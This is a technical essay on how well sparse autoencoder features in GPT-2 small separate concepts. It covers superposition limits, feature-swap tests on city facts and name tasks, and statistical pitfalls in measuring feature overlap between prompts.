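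Dorrell did find violations when using French and German Wikipedia articles or computer code. One feature that responds to islands and beaches in web text was also active inside nested indentation in code. An error adds to the training loss only as often as it occurs in the training text. If nested code is rare there, a second meaning of this kind adds almost nothing to the loss, and someone who looks only at examples from web text may never see it.

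### What 768 dimensions allow

Cui and colleagues' condition on directions can't hold for all the concepts in GPT-2 small. *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (2019) proves Rankin's theorem, which says that a space of *d* dimensions can contain at most 2*d* directions with no positive cosine between any two. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the limit is 1,536, far below the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary or the 24,576 features in one of Bloom's dictionaries. Mencattini and colleagues' concepts are perpendicular, which would limit them to 768.

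Both limits come from the mathematical assumptions, but the effects can still occur when those assumptions don't hold. Cui and colleagues' experiment used 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, where their condition allows only 40, and the features still became more monosemantic as the concepts became rarer. Mencattini and colleagues found their trade-off in artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, too many for all of them to be perpendicular. A bias also helps in real dictionaries, because it keeps small overlaps with other concepts from activating a feature.

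The number of concepts present at once is a more serious constraint than the total number. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a model needs if a simple linear probe is to read any of *m* concepts when up to *k* are present. They prove that a number proportional to

$$k^2 \log m$$

is enough, and that the true requirement is not much lower. Squaring the total number of concepts only doubles this figure, while doubling the number present quadruples it. They don't give the constants, so the formula doesn't yield a limit for 768 dimensions.

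That formula covers the worst combination of concepts. A typical case can be estimated by assuming that the directions are random and every concept present has a strength of one. The interference on a probe for an absent concept is then usually about √(*k*/768), where *k* is the number of concepts present. With 10 present, the interference is about 0.11, and fewer than one of 25,000 absent concepts would be expected to score above 0.5. With 65 present, about the L0 of Bloom's layer 8 dictionary, the interference is about 0.29, and roughly 1,000 would score above 0.5. GPT-2's directions aren't random, and training can reduce the overlaps between concepts that often occur together. But the estimate shows how a feature could respond to unrelated inputs even if its direction were exactly right.

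A larger dictionary doesn't remove this interference, because it comes from the limited number of dimensions in GPT-2's own vectors. The standard encoder doesn't remove it either. It adds a bias and an activation function to a linear probe, but Garg and colleagues prove that these additions don't greatly increase the number of concepts a model can store. If a method computes all the activations together instead of scoring each feature separately, the number of dimensions it needs grows only in proportion to *k*, up to a logarithmic factor. Such a method could recover concepts from GPT-2's vectors that a standard sparse autoencoder confuses.

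## Can features change one fact about an entity and leave others alone?

If GPT-2 small has some features for the country that Paris is in and others for its continent, a researcher should be able to make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Public dictionaries for GPT-2 small have failed this test, and the best of them did no better than the model's own neurons. Dictionaries trained on one narrow task have done better on a similar test.

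Activation patterns can't show whether such an edit will work. A feature may activate on every French city and still have no effect on the country GPT-2 outputs, because later layers may depend on other features for the country. This happened with relations in one version of Yang and colleagues' dictionary.

Ablating a feature measures its effect on the output but reveals little about what the feature represents. If GPT-2 stops answering "France" when a researcher removes a feature, that feature could represent France, Paris or cities in general. Replacing the feature's value with the one it takes in a prompt about another city allows a more specific prediction, that the answer should change to that city's country.

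### Swapping features between Paris and Tokyo

This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. For the prompts "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Tokyo is a city in the country of", it has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on the Tokyo prompt and record the features at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on the Paris prompt up to the same layer and compute the features at "Paris".
3. Set the chosen features to their Tokyo values, leave the others alone, and decode the result into a vector.
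4. Put this vector in place of the original one at "Paris" and run the remaining layers.

If the chosen features encode only the country, GPT-2 should now output "Japan". For a prompt about the continent, it should still output "Europe" after the same swap.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the usual argument for such swaps, which is that every component takes a value it would really have on some input. This isn't true when noise is added to a component or it is set to a constant. The combination of values can still be new to the model, since no real city is in both Japan and Europe.

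Two imaginary dictionaries show what the test measures.

| Dictionary | Active at "Paris" | Active at "Tokyo" | Answers after changing the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | France, Europe | Japan, Asia | Japan, Europe |
| One feature per city | Paris | Tokyo | Japan, Asia |

The first dictionary passes even though its "France" and "Japan" features are entity-specific, because a researcher can select all the country features together. The second fails because each feature combines a country and a continent. Narrow features are therefore an obstacle only when they combine the two facts.

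### The test on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger ran this test using RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities. They gave GPT-2 small five solved examples before each question and kept only the cities whose country and continent it identified correctly. They also dropped every city with a name longer than one token, which left 40. From these they built 1,600 interventions on the country and 1,600 on the continent. Since 1,600 is 40 × 40, they seem to have used every ordered pair of cities, including each city paired with itself. They used 70% of the interventions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

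To choose the features, they trained a mask with one value $m_i$ per feature:

$$f_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i^{\text{Paris}} + m_i\,f_i^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

A feature with $m_i = 1$ takes its Tokyo value, and one with $m_i = 0$ keeps its Paris value. Mask values can be between 0 and 1 at first, but training gradually pushes them to 0 or 1. The same mask has to work for all 40 cities.

The baseline applies such a mask to the 768 numbers of the residual stream vector, which Chaudhary and Geiger call neurons. The ceiling is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the correct answers to learn a rotation of the 768-dimensional space, then selects axes of the rotated space with the same kind of mask. DAS has a large advantage because a sparse autoencoder is trained without the answers, but it shows what is possible with linear directions.

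The table gives the results for changing the country. The score is the average of the two accuracies.

| Features | Layer 1: country changed | Layer 1: continent kept | Layer 1: score | Layer 5: country changed | Layer 5: continent kept | Layer 5: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94 | 98% | 91% | 94 |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71 | 97% | 49% | 73 |
| OpenAI | 95% | 51% | 73 | 88% | 53% | 70 |
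| Bloom | 49% | 36% | 43 | 79% | 48% | 64 |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 84% | 24% | 54 | 66% | 22% | 44 |
| Apollo, with the additional penalty | 86% | 33% | 59 | 66% | 22% | 44 |

In the reverse test, which changes the continent and keeps the country, every score was within five points of these. Across all layers, OpenAI's dictionary matched the neurons but never clearly beat them, while the other three dictionaries scored below the neurons. The OpenAI dictionary's two-point lead at layer 1 could easily be chance, because each test set has only about 320 interventions.

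DAS scored about 95 in the first seven layers. Its score then fell, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the model moving information about the city away from the city's token. They conclude that separate sets of directions encode the country and the continent, so a dictionary could in principle find them. The DAS score may be a little too high as a ceiling for dictionaries, because the same 40 cities appear in training and testing. With only 40 vectors in 768 dimensions, DAS could have found axes that separate the two facts only for these cities. Testing it on new cities would show whether it did.

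### What the reconstruction loses

A dictionary can also fail by losing the fact before any swap. Chaudhary and Geiger checked this by replacing the vector at the city with its reconstruction and asking GPT-2 the same questions. The table shows how much of its knowledge the model retained on two sets of prompts.

| Dictionary | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% and 95% | 88% and 90% |
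| Bloom | 56% and 47% | 77% and 86% |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 67% and 35% | 83% and 61% |
| Apollo, with the additional penalty | 1% and 0% | 84% and 76% |

At layer 5, OpenAI's dictionary kept 88% of the knowledge on the first set and changed the country correctly 88% of the time. For Bloom's, the figures were 77% and 79%. Much of the failure to change the country may therefore come from poor reconstruction rather than from features that mix facts. A fairer test would keep the original vector and add only the change made by the swap, so that the dictionary's errors don't count against its features.

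The Apollo results at layer 1 are hard to reconcile. With the additional penalty, reconstruction alone preserved only 1% of the knowledge, yet a swap through the same dictionary changed the country correctly 86% of the time. One of these figures may be wrong, or the two measurements may differ in some other way.

### Why a score near 70 may mean no separation

A method that can't separate the two facts at all could score 73, so that score doesn't establish even partial success. Many pairs of cities are on the same continent, and for a pair like Paris and Berlin, the continent stays "Europe" whatever happens to the features.

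In an invented example, 25 of the 40 cities are in Europe, 8 in North America, 5 in Asia and 2 in Africa, so 718 of the 1,600 pairs (25² + 8² + 5² + 2²), or 45%, share a continent. A mask that swaps everything always gets the country right and gets the continent right in 45% of pairs, for a score of 72.5. In the reverse test, a mask that swaps nothing gets the same score, because it always keeps the country and also gets the continent right in 45% of pairs.

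The real results look much like this. Country accuracy is high in both directions for the neurons and for OpenAI's dictionary, while continent accuracy is between 46 and 53%. The masks also fit this pattern. At layer 1, the mask for changing the country swapped 89% of the neurons, and the mask for changing the continent swapped only 12%. For OpenAI's dictionary, the masks swapped about 70% and 30% of the active features. Together with the accuracies, these shares suggest that the neurons and OpenAI's features achieved little or no separation. The shares alone are weak evidence, since DAS swapped 76% and 21% of its axes and did separate the facts.

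Chaudhary and Geiger also plot the score of an intervention that swaps nothing, which is a more informative baseline than zero. Counting only pairs of cities on different continents would be simpler still. A mask that swaps everything would then have a continent accuracy of 0% and a score of 50, and any higher score would require some separation.

### How later dictionaries have done

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied RAVEL to more than 200 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Its version also covers facts that are less closely related, such as whether a swap can move Paris to Japan while the people there still speak French. The nested Matryoshka dictionaries did best at ordinary sparsity levels, and every newer design beat the standard ReLU dictionary.

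Scores also rose with the number of active features and were highest with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature, as one would expect if composites are the problem. But more active features also improve the reconstruction, and this version of the test, too, runs the model on decoded vectors, so part of the gain may come from more accurate reconstruction. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports the same pattern, with some rival designs matching or beating its own separation score only when they had more than 1,000 active features.

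Newer training methods don't always help. *C²R* (2026) adds a constraint that reduces feature splitting and absorption, but its dictionaries did about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones of the same type. A dictionary can therefore improve at covering general concepts without improving at separating facts.

RAVEL scores are fairly repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmark five times on a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and got an average of 0.706 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The total score is the average of two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. The first part varied much more than the total, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the two parts must have moved in opposite directions by almost equal amounts. Each run therefore found a different compromise between changing the target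 and protecting the rest. Chanin also found that RAVEL could detect small differences between similar dictionaries, which most of the other measures he checked couldn't. However, nobody can check the score against known features, because the benchmark needs a real language model.

These scores aren't comparable with the score of about 70 for GPT-2 small, because the models, facts and cities differ. The comparison with simpler methods is more useful. Across its tasks, *MIB* found that DAS was best at locating concepts and that autoencoder features were no better than neurons, as Chaudhary and Geiger had found in GPT-2.

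### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small can't do most of the tasks in *MIB*. It answers at most 10% of the arithmetic and multiple-choice questions correctly, but it correctly completes 92% of prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses this task to test whether features can change one part of what the model tracks.

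Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads do the task and what information they pass on. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three properties: the recipient (Mary), the repeated name (John) and the order of the two names. They then built a supervised dictionary by averaging. The feature for Mary as recipient is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \operatorname{mean}(a \mid \text{recipient is Mary}) - \operatorname{mean}(a)$$

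where *a* is the vector at one point in the circuit, such as the output of a head. Each vector is then approximately the overall average plus three features, one for each property. To change the recipient from Mary to Alice, a researcher subtracts one feature and adds another:

$$a' = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Alice}}$$

An edit counts as successful if GPT-2 then predicts the same word as when it receives the actual vector from a prompt about Alice.

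Sparse autoencoder features have no such built-in meanings, so a search picked the features for each edit. To get as close to the new vector as possible, it could remove features from the original vector or add features from the new one, up to *k* in total. The chosen features could differ from prompt to prompt, unlike the mask in the city test.

This freedom creates a loophole. A dictionary with a separate feature for each combination of two names and an order could make any edit by replacing one feature, but that would also replace everything else in the vector. With 216 names, such a dictionary would need about 93,000 features. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

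The results depend heavily on the training method and on whether a dictionary was trained on sentences from the task or on web text.

| Dictionary | Features changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 (one removed, one added) | Serves as the standard |
| Task sentences, TopK or gated | 2 | Close to the supervised dictionary, with TopK the best |
| Task sentences, standard L1 | 2 to 6 | Clearly worse, and little better with more features |
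| Web text, standard L1 | Often 32 or more | Worse still, and some edits fail even with 32 |

The gated design computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. The TopK result is the best evidence so far that autoencoder features can edit one property of a GPT-2 prompt almost as precisely as supervised ones. But those dictionaries were trained only on sentences from the task and were allowed three active features, the same as the number of properties, and general dictionaries lack these advantages. In a separate test, Makelov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on all the training text of a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Changing as many as eight features still had less effect than a supervised edit.

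The figure of 32 comes from the first version of the paper, which also reports a control experiment. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained task dictionaries with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These dictionaries gave much less control over the task than ordinary task dictionaries, but about as much as dictionaries trained on web text.

Edits may need several features partly because of how the dictionaries represent names. One feature covered 23 names, 12 of which begin with E, while another covered only Ashley. Makelov and colleagues think both kinds of dictionary mostly use features for small, overlapping groups of names. If one feature is active for John and Mary and another for John and Alex, only John activates both. Changing John to someone else would then require changing both features.

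### A stronger name hides a weaker one

Some edits fail because the dictionary has no clear feature for the property. One head in layer 10 uses both the recipient and the repeated name to determine which earlier word to attend to, and removing either changes the model's preference for the right name by about the same amount. Yet across many settings, the best dictionary had a reasonably accurate feature for 85% of recipients, while no dictionary had one for more than 10% of repeated names. The largest dictionaries had 8,192 features, about 16 times as many as the supervised one.

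Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion and suspect that signal strength causes it. The supervised features for recipients were slightly longer than those for repeated names. As the researchers subtracted more of the recipient features from the vectors, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated names. They found a similar effect in artificial data where the two sets of concepts differed only in length, but the effect disappeared when they accepted less accurate features.

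The loss suggests why a small difference can matter. For a concept of strength *s* that is at right angles to everything else, adding a feature under an L1 penalty reduces the loss by

$$\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

if *s* is greater than λ/2. With λ = 1.6, a concept of strength 1.2 is worth 0.16 and one of strength 1.0 only 0.04. A 20% difference in strength becomes a fourfold difference in value. The strength of a signal in the vector is a poor guide to its importance, so a dictionary can leave out something the model relies on.

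### One property, many features

In the same layer 10 head, the dictionaries often used ten or more features for the order of the two names, although two should be enough because the order has only two values. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with the same order. These sets hardly overlapped, and Makelov and colleagues could find no meaning in them. They call this over-splitting. It differs from the splitting of a base64 feature into letters and digits, where each part had a meaning.

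Overfitting doesn't fully explain the over-splitting, because the features were more similar than chance across different starting points and training sets. A toy model shows how the loss could favour over-splitting. Each vector has 100 dimensions and belongs to one of two groups, whose centres lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a distance of 2. The rest of the vector is random noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension. The group accounts for only 4 of the average squared length of 104, so an ideal pair of features leaves nearly all of the error. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly chosen features gets a lower loss because it can also reconstruct some of the noise. This holds at every penalty tried, and more training data wouldn't change it.

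In GPT-2, a researcher who finds one of the ten features could therefore easily miss that it is about order. Changing the order in every prompt would also require finding the other nine. Makelov and colleagues point out that two clean features may not be part of the most efficient description, so the autoencoder hasn't necessarily failed.

### Why "the keys" causes errors

Correlations can also be misleading in the name task. In May 2026, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features that predict when GPT-2 small answers incorrectly. The model answered 239 of their 300 prompts correctly. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects.

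Removing feature 17,491, which is labeled as being about cryptographic keys, did not improve the model's answers, even though the feature was 56 times as active on failures as on successes. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it at every token of the 45 prompts, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. This counts against the obvious explanation for the failures, that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

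Two further checks count against this explanation. A simple classifier predicted failures equally well from the 768 numbers of the original vector and from the 100 most relevant features. When the researchers generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds, "the keys" still caused failures at least 75% of the time, so the word's effect is real. But a different feature had the strongest link to failure each time, so the data don't single out this feature.

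The way they measured activation explains much of the link. They averaged each feature over the last three tokens, which in these prompts are "the", "keys" and "to". A feature for the word "key" would be active there whether or not it affected the answer.

The failures may have little to do with names. "Gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", and the scoring counted any word other than the right name as a failure. Such errors were common in Makelov and colleagues' prompts. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one about 99% of the time but predicted it outright only about 91% of the time, so most of its errors were other words. Comparing the probabilities of the two names on the "keys" prompts would show whether the model still preferred the right one.

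Removing one feature at layer 8 also leaves other explanations open. The cause could be spread over several features, or it could have taken effect in the first eight layers, before the feature was removed. An interchange intervention could test these explanations by setting groups of features, layer by layer, to the values they have when the object is "a book".

### Are the tests fair to the dictionaries?

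These results may partly reflect the use of older dictionaries. TopK did better than the standard design in both GPT-2 studies, and Matryoshka dictionaries did better still on Gemma 2 2B. But Matryoshka's advantage on a related test, which removes one of two correlated concepts, disappeared in Pythia-160M. That model is close to GPT-2 small in size, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent the tested concepts less clearly. Better dictionaries may therefore help less in GPT-2 small than they did in Gemma 2 2B.

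Another reply is that people chose the concepts, and GPT-2 may not divide its knowledge into "country" and "continent". If it doesn't, a dictionary could describe the model well and still fail the test. Makelov and colleagues raise this concern about earlier evaluations, including the city test, and admit that it applies to their own.

Both studies offer a partial answer. Neither test requires one feature per concept, since the mask and the search can select any group of features. The supervised methods also show that the chosen concepts can be separated in GPT-2's vectors, at least for the cities and names tested. The choice of concepts did matter in the name task. When Makelov and colleagues instead described prompts by the first, second and third name, the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly. If the features can't change a city's country without changing anything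 else, that is a real limitation for anyone who wants to make such an edit, whatever the reason.

A city's country determines its continent, and training favours a composite feature when two concepts are linked this way. In the name task, the researchers varied the two names and their order independently, so training on those sentences gave much less advantage to features that combined them. This may be part of why the task dictionaries did better. The city test may therefore exaggerate how badly GPT-2's features separate facts in general. A test using facts that vary more independently, such as a city's country and whether it is on the coast, would measure any exaggeration, provided that GPT-2 small has learned those facts.

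## What does it mean when related inputs share features?

When two inputs activate many of the same features, they have something in common at that point in the model, but it may be only a word or a position in the text. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" both end in "is", have five tokens, and are completed by the name of a capital. A researcher can't tell from the number of shared features which of these similarities matters. To find out, the researcher has to compare these prompts with others that share only some of the similarities.

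### Three measures of overlap

Suppose a dictionary for one of GPT-2's late layers gives these invented activations at the last token of the two prompts:

| Feature | France prompt | Japan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The word "is" | 10 | 10 |
| A request for a capital | 4 | 4 |
| France | 5 | 0 |
| A country in Europe | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 5 |
| A country in Asia | 0 | 3 |

The simplest measure is the number of features active on both prompts, which is two. The Jaccard score divides this by the number active on either:

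$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{2}{6} = 0.33$$

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of active features. Both measures treat an activation of 0.1 the same as an activation of 10. The cosine takes strength into account. If *f* and *g* are the two lists of activations, with one entry for every feature in the dictionary, then

$$\cos(f,g) = \frac{f \cdot g}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} = \frac{10 \times 10 + 4 \times 4}{150} = 0.77$$

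The prompts look mostly different by Jaccard score but mostly alike by cosine similarity. The strong "is" feature causes much of this disagreement. Without it, the Jaccard score is 0.20 and the cosine similarity is 0.32, so most of the original cosine similarity came from a feature unrelated to countries or capitals.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Unrelated inputs also share features. If all *N* features in a dictionary are equally likely to be active, two random sets of *n* features have an average of

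$$\frac{n^2}{N}$$

features in common. For OpenAI's narrower GPT-2 dictionaries, with 32 active features out of 32,768, this is about 0.03. By this standard, even one shared feature would be remarkable.

But some features are active far more often than others. If feature *i* is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and features are otherwise independent, two random tokens share an average of

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

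features. The most common features dominate this sum. Twelve features that were each active on half of all tokens would add three shared features. GPT-2 small has a few that come close. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the most frequently active features in a range of dictionaries for layer 8. One is active on about 40% of tokens, increasingly so later in the text. Another, active on about 35%, favours early positions. A third, active on about 30%, marks the first token, and a feature for repetition is active on about 20%. Together these four contribute 0.41 shared features, 13 times the figure for random sets.

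The chance level is even higher for short prompts. The last tokens of two five-word prompts are both early in the text, so the feature for early positions is probably active on both. The first-token feature is also often weakly active at later positions, where its activations look uninterpretable and may be interference, so two unrelated prompts can share it.

Real but unrelated texts make a better baseline than random sets. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared English sentences with unrelated Russian ones in Gemma 3 27B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features, and found an average Jaccard score of 0.13. With about 22 features active at the end of each sentence, that is roughly five shared features, while random sets of the same size would share 0.03 on average.

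Cosines also need a baseline. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) compares the vectors entering layer 1 of GPT-2 small for random ten-token pieces of web text. After they subtracted the dictionary's bias, the average cosine between two vectors was about 0.42. This cosine is between the model's own vectors rather than lists of feature activations, but it shows how similar two unrelated inputs can look.

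They also found that the features active on a token are related to one another. They built artificial vectors by replacing each active feature with another of similar frequency, then moved real vectors gradually towards them. The model's final layer changed abruptly after about 50 steps on average, compared with 41 when the target was a real vector. When they also preserved the cosines between the strongest feature and the others, the average fell to 43. A chance level calculated as if features were independent does not account for these relationships.

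Combining features across many tokens can make overlap meaningless. A feature active on 1% of tokens has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a passage of 200 tokens, and a 75% chance of appearing in both of two such passages. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average Jaccard score of 0.906 between the features active in different tasks. But only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features were active, and each task's set combined features from many messages. The paper warns that the score may be inflated and recommends comparing it with scores for random sets of the same size. Karne had a similar problem when he used each feature's highest activation anywhere in a sentence, which pushed the scores close to 1. Using only the last token separated related from unrelated sentences much more clearly.

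### Matched texts in GPT-2 small

The most direct evidence for GPT-2 small comes from a 2026 blog post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, which compares texts with the same content in different forms. It uses 688 texts, grouped into 241 sets, on topics such as mathematics, Python code and formal English. One set contains "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For the non-English topic, the texts are in Spanish, French and German.

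The author first looked for features selective for each combination of topic and form, such as simple mathematics in symbols. A feature's score was the number of texts of that kind on which its activation was at least 5, minus the number of texts on other topics on which it reached the same threshold. The Jaccard scores compare the sets of the five most selective features for two forms of the same topic. The cosines compare the activations of all the features in the dictionary.

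| Comparison | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard score of the most selective features, same topic | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of forms that share no selective feature | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Overlap of the 20 most active features, same topic | 18.9% | 60.3% |
| Cosine, same topic in different forms | 0.503 | 0.825 |
| Cosine, different topics | 0.137 | 0.695 |

An earlier analysis of the same texts gave a Jaccard score of 0.13 for GPT-2 small. Two sets of five features with one in common score 1/9, or 0.11, so two forms of a topic typically share about one selective feature. The author concludes that selective features detect the form of a text, while the overall pattern of activation reflects its meaning.

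The two results are compatible because cosine similarity takes activation strength into account, while the Jaccard score only counts which features are active. Suppose two forms of a topic share one feature with an activation of 10, and each also activates 25 features of its own at a strength of 2. The cosine is 100 / 200, or 0.5, but the Jaccard score is only 1 / 51, or about 0.02. A few strong features can therefore make two patterns similar by cosine even if most of their active features differ. A related explanation in the post is that several forms can share broadly active features while their most selective features differ.

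### Does a low Jaccard score mean that features detect form?

The selection method may account for much of the low score. Each combination of topic and form had about 34 texts, compared with nearly 600 on other topics. A feature active on all 34 of the right texts and on 6% of the others would score about zero. A general feature for quantities could easily score this low, because quantities also appear in code and formal writing, while a feature for a symbol that occurs only in the mathematical texts would score very well.

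*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found evidence of the same bias in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B. It selected features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Individual words or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of them, and none proved to be a genuine reasoning feature. Three selectivity measures picked largely the same features, so agreement between measures didn't show that a feature tracked reasoning.

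Taking only five features also lowers the score. Suppose two forms activate the same 20 equally selective features, and chance differences in wording determine which five are listed for each form. The two lists would then share an average of 1.25 features, and the average Jaccard score would be 0.15, as in GPT-2 small. About 19% of pairs would share no features, compared with 32% in the study. The forms probably differ somewhat in their selective features, but a score of 0.15 alone doesn't show that.

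"8-3" and "Eight minus three" also have no tokens in common, and GPT-2 small is poor at arithmetic, so it may never represent them as the same problem. The lack of shared features could therefore be due to the model as much as the dictionary.

### Does a high cosine mean that features detect meaning?

The cosines have the opposite weakness, because texts on the same topic often share words. One conversational set contains "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today". In the social media texts, two forms often differ only in whether they include emoji. Similar activations would be unsurprising in these cases even if the features responded only to words.

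The cosines also seem to compare averages over all the texts of one kind, not single texts. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each text and leaves what they share. If two texts had a cosine of only 0.03, and the rest of their activations were unrelated, averages over 34 such texts would have a cosine of about 0.5. The study's measure for individual texts, the silhouette score, does show a much weaker effect. It runs from −1 to 1 and compares a text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. In GPT-2 small, grouping by topic scored only 0.042 higher than grouping by form.

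*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a stricter test of meaning, which is to find another passage from the same document by comparing feature activations. The two passages have a word-level Jaccard score of at most 0.1, and all the candidates are the same length as the correct one. Applying the Jaccard limit to the matched texts would remove most of the conversational sets and show how much of the cosine of 0.50 depends on shared words.

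In Gemma 2 9B, the gap between topics looks smaller, but this may be misleading. Suppose every text has the same always-active component, which accounts for a share *c* of the squared length of its activations. If the remaining parts of two texts have a cosine of *r*, the whole has a cosine of

$$c + (1-c)\,r$$

With *c* = 0.65, GPT-2's cosines of 0.503 and 0.137 become 0.83 and 0.70, almost exactly the same as Gemma's. The difference between the models could therefore come entirely from features that are active on nearly every input. However, the post gives slightly different averages elsewhere, 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma and 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2. With those figures, Gemma would separate topics somewhat better than GPT-2, even after allowing for a common component.

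### What shared features can reflect

Similar problems arise when comparing factual prompts. The features that "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" have in common could reflect any of the following:

- the words "the", "capital", "of" and "is", or the template as a whole
- the position of the token in the prompt
- features that are active on most text
- the relation, "capital of"
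- the general fact that the prompt asks about a country

If the second prompt were "The currency of France is", they could reflect the entity instead of the relation.

When related inputs share features in GPT-2 small, shared words are a likely explanation. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of features were activated by a single token. Many of the features active at "is" may therefore respond to "is" itself, whatever the prompt is about. Shared position is another possible explanation, but it is harder to notice because a list of words doesn't show it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features in another model that track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Two prompts with the same template match on all of these distances.

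Karne separated some of these influences by changing the script, language or wording of 300 sentences while keeping their meaning. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so he could change the script without changing the words.

| What differs between the two sentences | Average Jaccard score |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
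| Language, in the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these, and meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that some features in Gemma 3 27B respond to content and not just to words. But unrelated sentences usually differ in topic and in the people or places they mention, as well as in what they claim, so the comparison can't show whether the features represent the claim or only the subject matter. Sentences that make different claims about the same person would be a better control.

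The labels of shared features don't reliably show why related inputs share them, either. Karne checked 60 cases in which a feature was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but not on a Serbian one. The concept named in the label was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, so in the rest the label didn't explain why the English and Russian versions shared the feature.

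Testing features on paraphrases can be misleading without unrelated sentences as a control, as *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) illustrates for TopK dictionaries. When a rare feature was active on a sentence, it was also active on a paraphrase of that sentence 69% of the time, but it was active on paraphrases of other sentences 45% of the time. The first rate alone would therefore overstate how much the features respond to meaning. A proposed repair raised the rates to 76% and 51%. This made the features more consistent, but hardly any better at distinguishing the right paraphrase from a wrong one, because the gap between the rates grew by only one percentage point.

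The part of a model's state that helps it recall a fact may not specify which fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested this by copying a state from one prompt into another where the model otherwise fails to retrieve a fact it has learned. In Pythia-410M at layer 4, a state from a prompt about the same fact restored the right answer 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a state from a prompt about a different fact, 94.6% for prompts about currencies, and 92.8% for prompts about populations. The prompts shared something that helped recall but was largely independent of the relation.

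By layer 6, transferred states restored 70 to 78% of the answers if they came from a prompt that mentioned an entity, and about 2% if they didn't. Two prompts about capitals might therefore share features that mark "a question about some entity", which would be easy to mistake for features about capitals.

### A comparison that separates the explanations

A researcher can find out why two prompts share features by comparing one prompt with several others that differ from it in known ways. The table compares other prompts with "The capital of France is", using invented counts for a dictionary with about 65 active features per token.

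| Second prompt | What it shares with the reference | Shared features at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of sleep is | Template | 12 |
| The currency of Japan is | Template, question about a country | 17 |
| The capital of Japan is | The same, plus the relation | 22 |
| The currency of France is | Template, question about a country, entity | 24 |
| Japan's unit of money is | Question about a country | 14 |
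| Japan's seat of government is | Question about a country, relation | 16 |
| France's seat of government is | Question about a country, relation, entity | 25 |

The "capital of" relation accounts for only 5 of the 22 features that the two capital prompts share (22 − 17), because the prompt about the currency of Japan already shares 17 features with the reference. Of those 17, 12 don't depend on the prompt being about a country. The entity accounts for 7 features (24 − 17).

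Those five features could still respond to the word "capital" rather than to the relation. The last three prompts test this by avoiding the word. Changing the question about Japan from its money to its seat of government adds only 2 features (16 − 14). In this example, most of the features that seemed to represent the relation would depend on the word. These three prompts are one token longer than the others but the same length as each other, so position doesn't affect the difference between them.

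The paraphrase about France shares 25 features with the reference, 9 more than the same question about Japan, but the entity accounted for only 7 before. The other two might be features that need both the entity and the relation, such as one for the expected answer, "Paris". Neither "The capital of Japan is" nor "The currency of France is" would reveal such a feature.

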